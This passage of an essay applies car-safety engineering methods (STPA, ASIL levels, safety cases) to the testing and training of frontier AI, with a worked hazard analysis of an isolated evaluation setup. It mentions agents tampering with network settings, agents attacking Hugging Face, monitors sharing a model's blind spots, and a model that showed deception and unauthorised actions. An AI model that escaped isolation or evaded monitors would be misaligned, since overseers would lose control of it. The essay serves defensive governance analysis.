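The analysts start by identifying the possible losses: outsiders could lose data or services, someone could steal the model, or the developer could release it on the basis of a false result. In the dangerous state for the first loss, the model is running without its safeguards and can reach outside systems.

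The control structure has four controllers. The developer's test manager grants and withdraws access to the model. The tester's engineer starts and stops each run. The cloud provider's network software allows or blocks connections. The model is also a controller, since it operates the tools on the test machine and receives their output.

The analysts then examine the engineer's command to start a run:

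| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The test never takes place, and the developer releases the model without the result |
| Given when it does harm | The run starts while the test machine can reach the internet |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The run starts before the monitoring does |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The run continues after the model has contacted an outside system |

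The second row is the unsafe control action to follow up. The engineer might start the run because the setup document describes the machine as isolated, although a colleague has since opened a connection to install software. An outsider, or an agent in an earlier run, might also have changed the settings on purpose. In all these cases the engineer's picture of the network is wrong, and nothing corrects it. The agreement can require the missing feedback:

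| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Check | Before every run, the tester's engineer confirms from the test machine that no outside address can be reached |
| Who answers for it | The developer's security manager, by name |
| Support | The cloud provider supplies the current network settings and the connection log |
| Condition for starting | The developer's system gives access to the model only if the machine passed the check within the past hour |
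| If the check fails | The run does not start, and the tester informs both companies' managers the same day |

The condition for starting is the most useful part because it still works if the engineer forgets the check. But the entry doesn't cover a connection that opens during the run. That problem belongs to the last row of the first table and needs its own entry, which would have both companies watch outgoing connections and let either stop the run without asking the other. The check would also miss an indirect route like OpenAI's package store, so someone also has to be responsible for testing the shared services.

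Researchers have started to apply STPA to frontier AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that frontier developers did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a scenario from an earlier paper on AI control (safeguards intended to work even if the model tries to get round them) to derive a list of unsafe control actions. He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of existing methods such as capability thresholds and emergency procedures.

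This result is encouraging, but it comes from one researcher's analysis of a published scenario. As with SAHARA, a longer list of problems is weak evidence that a method prevents more harm. A better trial would give two teams a design like OpenAI's test system, with only one team using STPA, and compare whether they notice the package store. STPA has an advantage for AI because it doesn't need failure rates, but developers would still need another way to decide which problems to fix first.

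### Reassessment after release

The duty to keep reassessing a product transfers easily to AI, because pre-release tests miss problems there too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of employees a model that could work on long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and restored limited access.

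An AI developer usually runs its model on its own servers, so it can withdraw the model from everyone at once. Car makers are slower, and many owners of the hacked Jeep took months to get their update. An AI developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

Reassessment also has a legal basis in the European Union. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety and security reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. Those changes are more useful triggers than a fixed schedule, because in six months a developer may have replaced the model, or customers may have connected it to thousands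 of new tools.

### Grading the rigour

Frontier AI developers already use graded assurance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies, which are built around thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security level for all work involving its Astra model and all other cyber-related work. A less capable model can run under lighter rules, much as an ASIL A function in a car needs less rigorous development than an ASIL D function.

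A car maker can assign an ASIL before anyone writes the software, but an AI developer finds out how capable a model is by training and testing it, so the model's level may change during that work. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It extended the alert rules to all use of the model with tools, and a significant number of training and testing jobs had to wait until their systems met the stricter requirements. The committee behind the cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) kept them stable to avoid this kind of disruption. An AI developer could avoid some of this disruption by setting the level in advance for the most capable model it might plausibly produce, and lowering it only after tests.

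The levels are also less exact than ASILs. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined mainly the first version of Anthropic's framework. She criticised its open-ended safety levels and the weak justification for its numerical thresholds, and wanted a way to hold a developer accountable for rating a model too low. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework, but her point about accountability still applies to any company that rates its own product.

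For systems at its highest safety integrity level, ISO 26262 requires an assessor from another department. An internal audit department could fill this role at an AI developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses this option and notes that models can cause harm before release through internal misuse, theft or their own actions.

### Safety cases for training runs

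Much of the earlier work on safety cases for AI concerned the decision to release a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a safety case as an argument for a particular deployment of a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which aims to rethink the foundations of safety cases, also defines them in terms of deployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage before anyone had decided to release them.

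On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A Chinese news report, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main steps:

1. The training team argues that the run is safe, covering alignment, isolation and monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
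3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The last step closely resembles what Johnson and Kelly wanted their links between safety and security arguments to do. It has the same difficulty, because someone has to notice that a flaw in, for example, a package store undermines a claim about isolation. The vetoes give the head of safety some protection from a research leader who is trying to meet a schedule. Auditors are also supposed to have enough access to verify the case, and the senior leader in charge of a run is responsible for both the case and the response to incidents.

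The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, although OpenAI's later stage reviews extend to deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there was no record yet of how often anyone used a veto or how good the dissents were.

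Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against using safety cases as the main way of deciding how fast to proceed. He criticizes a system in which outside auditors can stop a company from deploying a model if its argument is unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue. He adds that such a system would not cover harm that doesn't depend on deployment, such as when people steal a company's research and then build a dangerous model themselves.

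OpenAI's proposal partly answers the second objection because it covers training. But its isolation measures are designed to contain a model, and preventing theft is a separate task. SAE gave a similar reason for a separate security process in cars, where a safety analysis includes little about theft. A training safety case should therefore at least state who is responsible for protecting the weights and the research. The first objection is harder to answer, and it is a good reason not to treat an approved case as proof of safety. Writing a case can still expose an unchecked assumption about a network.

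### What cars have and AI models lack

Engineers can specify what a headlamp should do, but there is no comparable agreement on how a general-purpose model should behave in every situation. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), by a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance research community, explains that a safety argument normally starts with a system's boundary, operating conditions and intended use. According to the paper, all of these raise unsolved scientific questions for advanced AI. For example, if an agent's boundary is its sandbox, the analysis may leave out the package store. If the boundary includes everything the agent might reach, the developer has to analyse much of the internet.

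Some requirements, however, are clear even without a complete specification. "No agent in this test contacts an outside computer" is as easy to check as many requirements for a brake controller. The methods therefore transfer best to the computers, permissions and people around a model. The draft revision of IEC 61508 makes a similar division. It cannot cover some AI software, but engineers can still apply integrity levels to the hardware.

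Security engineers have never had statistics on attackers, so they rate the difficulty of an attack instead. Developers of frontier AI can do the same, which makes their lack of failure statistics less of an obstacle. But these ratings depend on analysts roughly knowing what an attacker can do, and each new model may be able to do more than the last. A model that behaves like an intelligent adversary also weakens redundancy. Two monitors built from the same model may miss the same trick, just as two safety channels with the same software can share a flaw. Developers can address these problems by including the model among the attackers in their threat analysis, as in Mylius's scenario, and by using monitors that differ from the model and from each other.

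Fast release cycles leave little time for these methods. In the brake controller example, analysing, testing and reviewing a small patch took 42 days. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release after tests showed more deception and more actions beyond what users had authorised. Developers set their own schedules and can slow down, but a company that does so risks losing customers to a competitor.

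No authority approves AI models the way national authorities approve vehicle types under UN regulations. The US government came closest in June 2026, when it restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* calls this a de facto approval system in which nobody, including the government, knew the requirements. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk, but AISI doesn't seek to impose requirements.

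OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A strong US law would be difficult to pass even after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives (80,000 Hours, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

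An industry can write standards before a law requires them. The car industry had a voluntary guidebook in 2016 and a standard in 2021, and approval rules for new vehicle types took effect in the European Union in 2022. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for AI safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could publish requirements for isolating test systems and dividing duties with outside testers. It could not refuse to approve a model, but a future authority could enforce the requirements.
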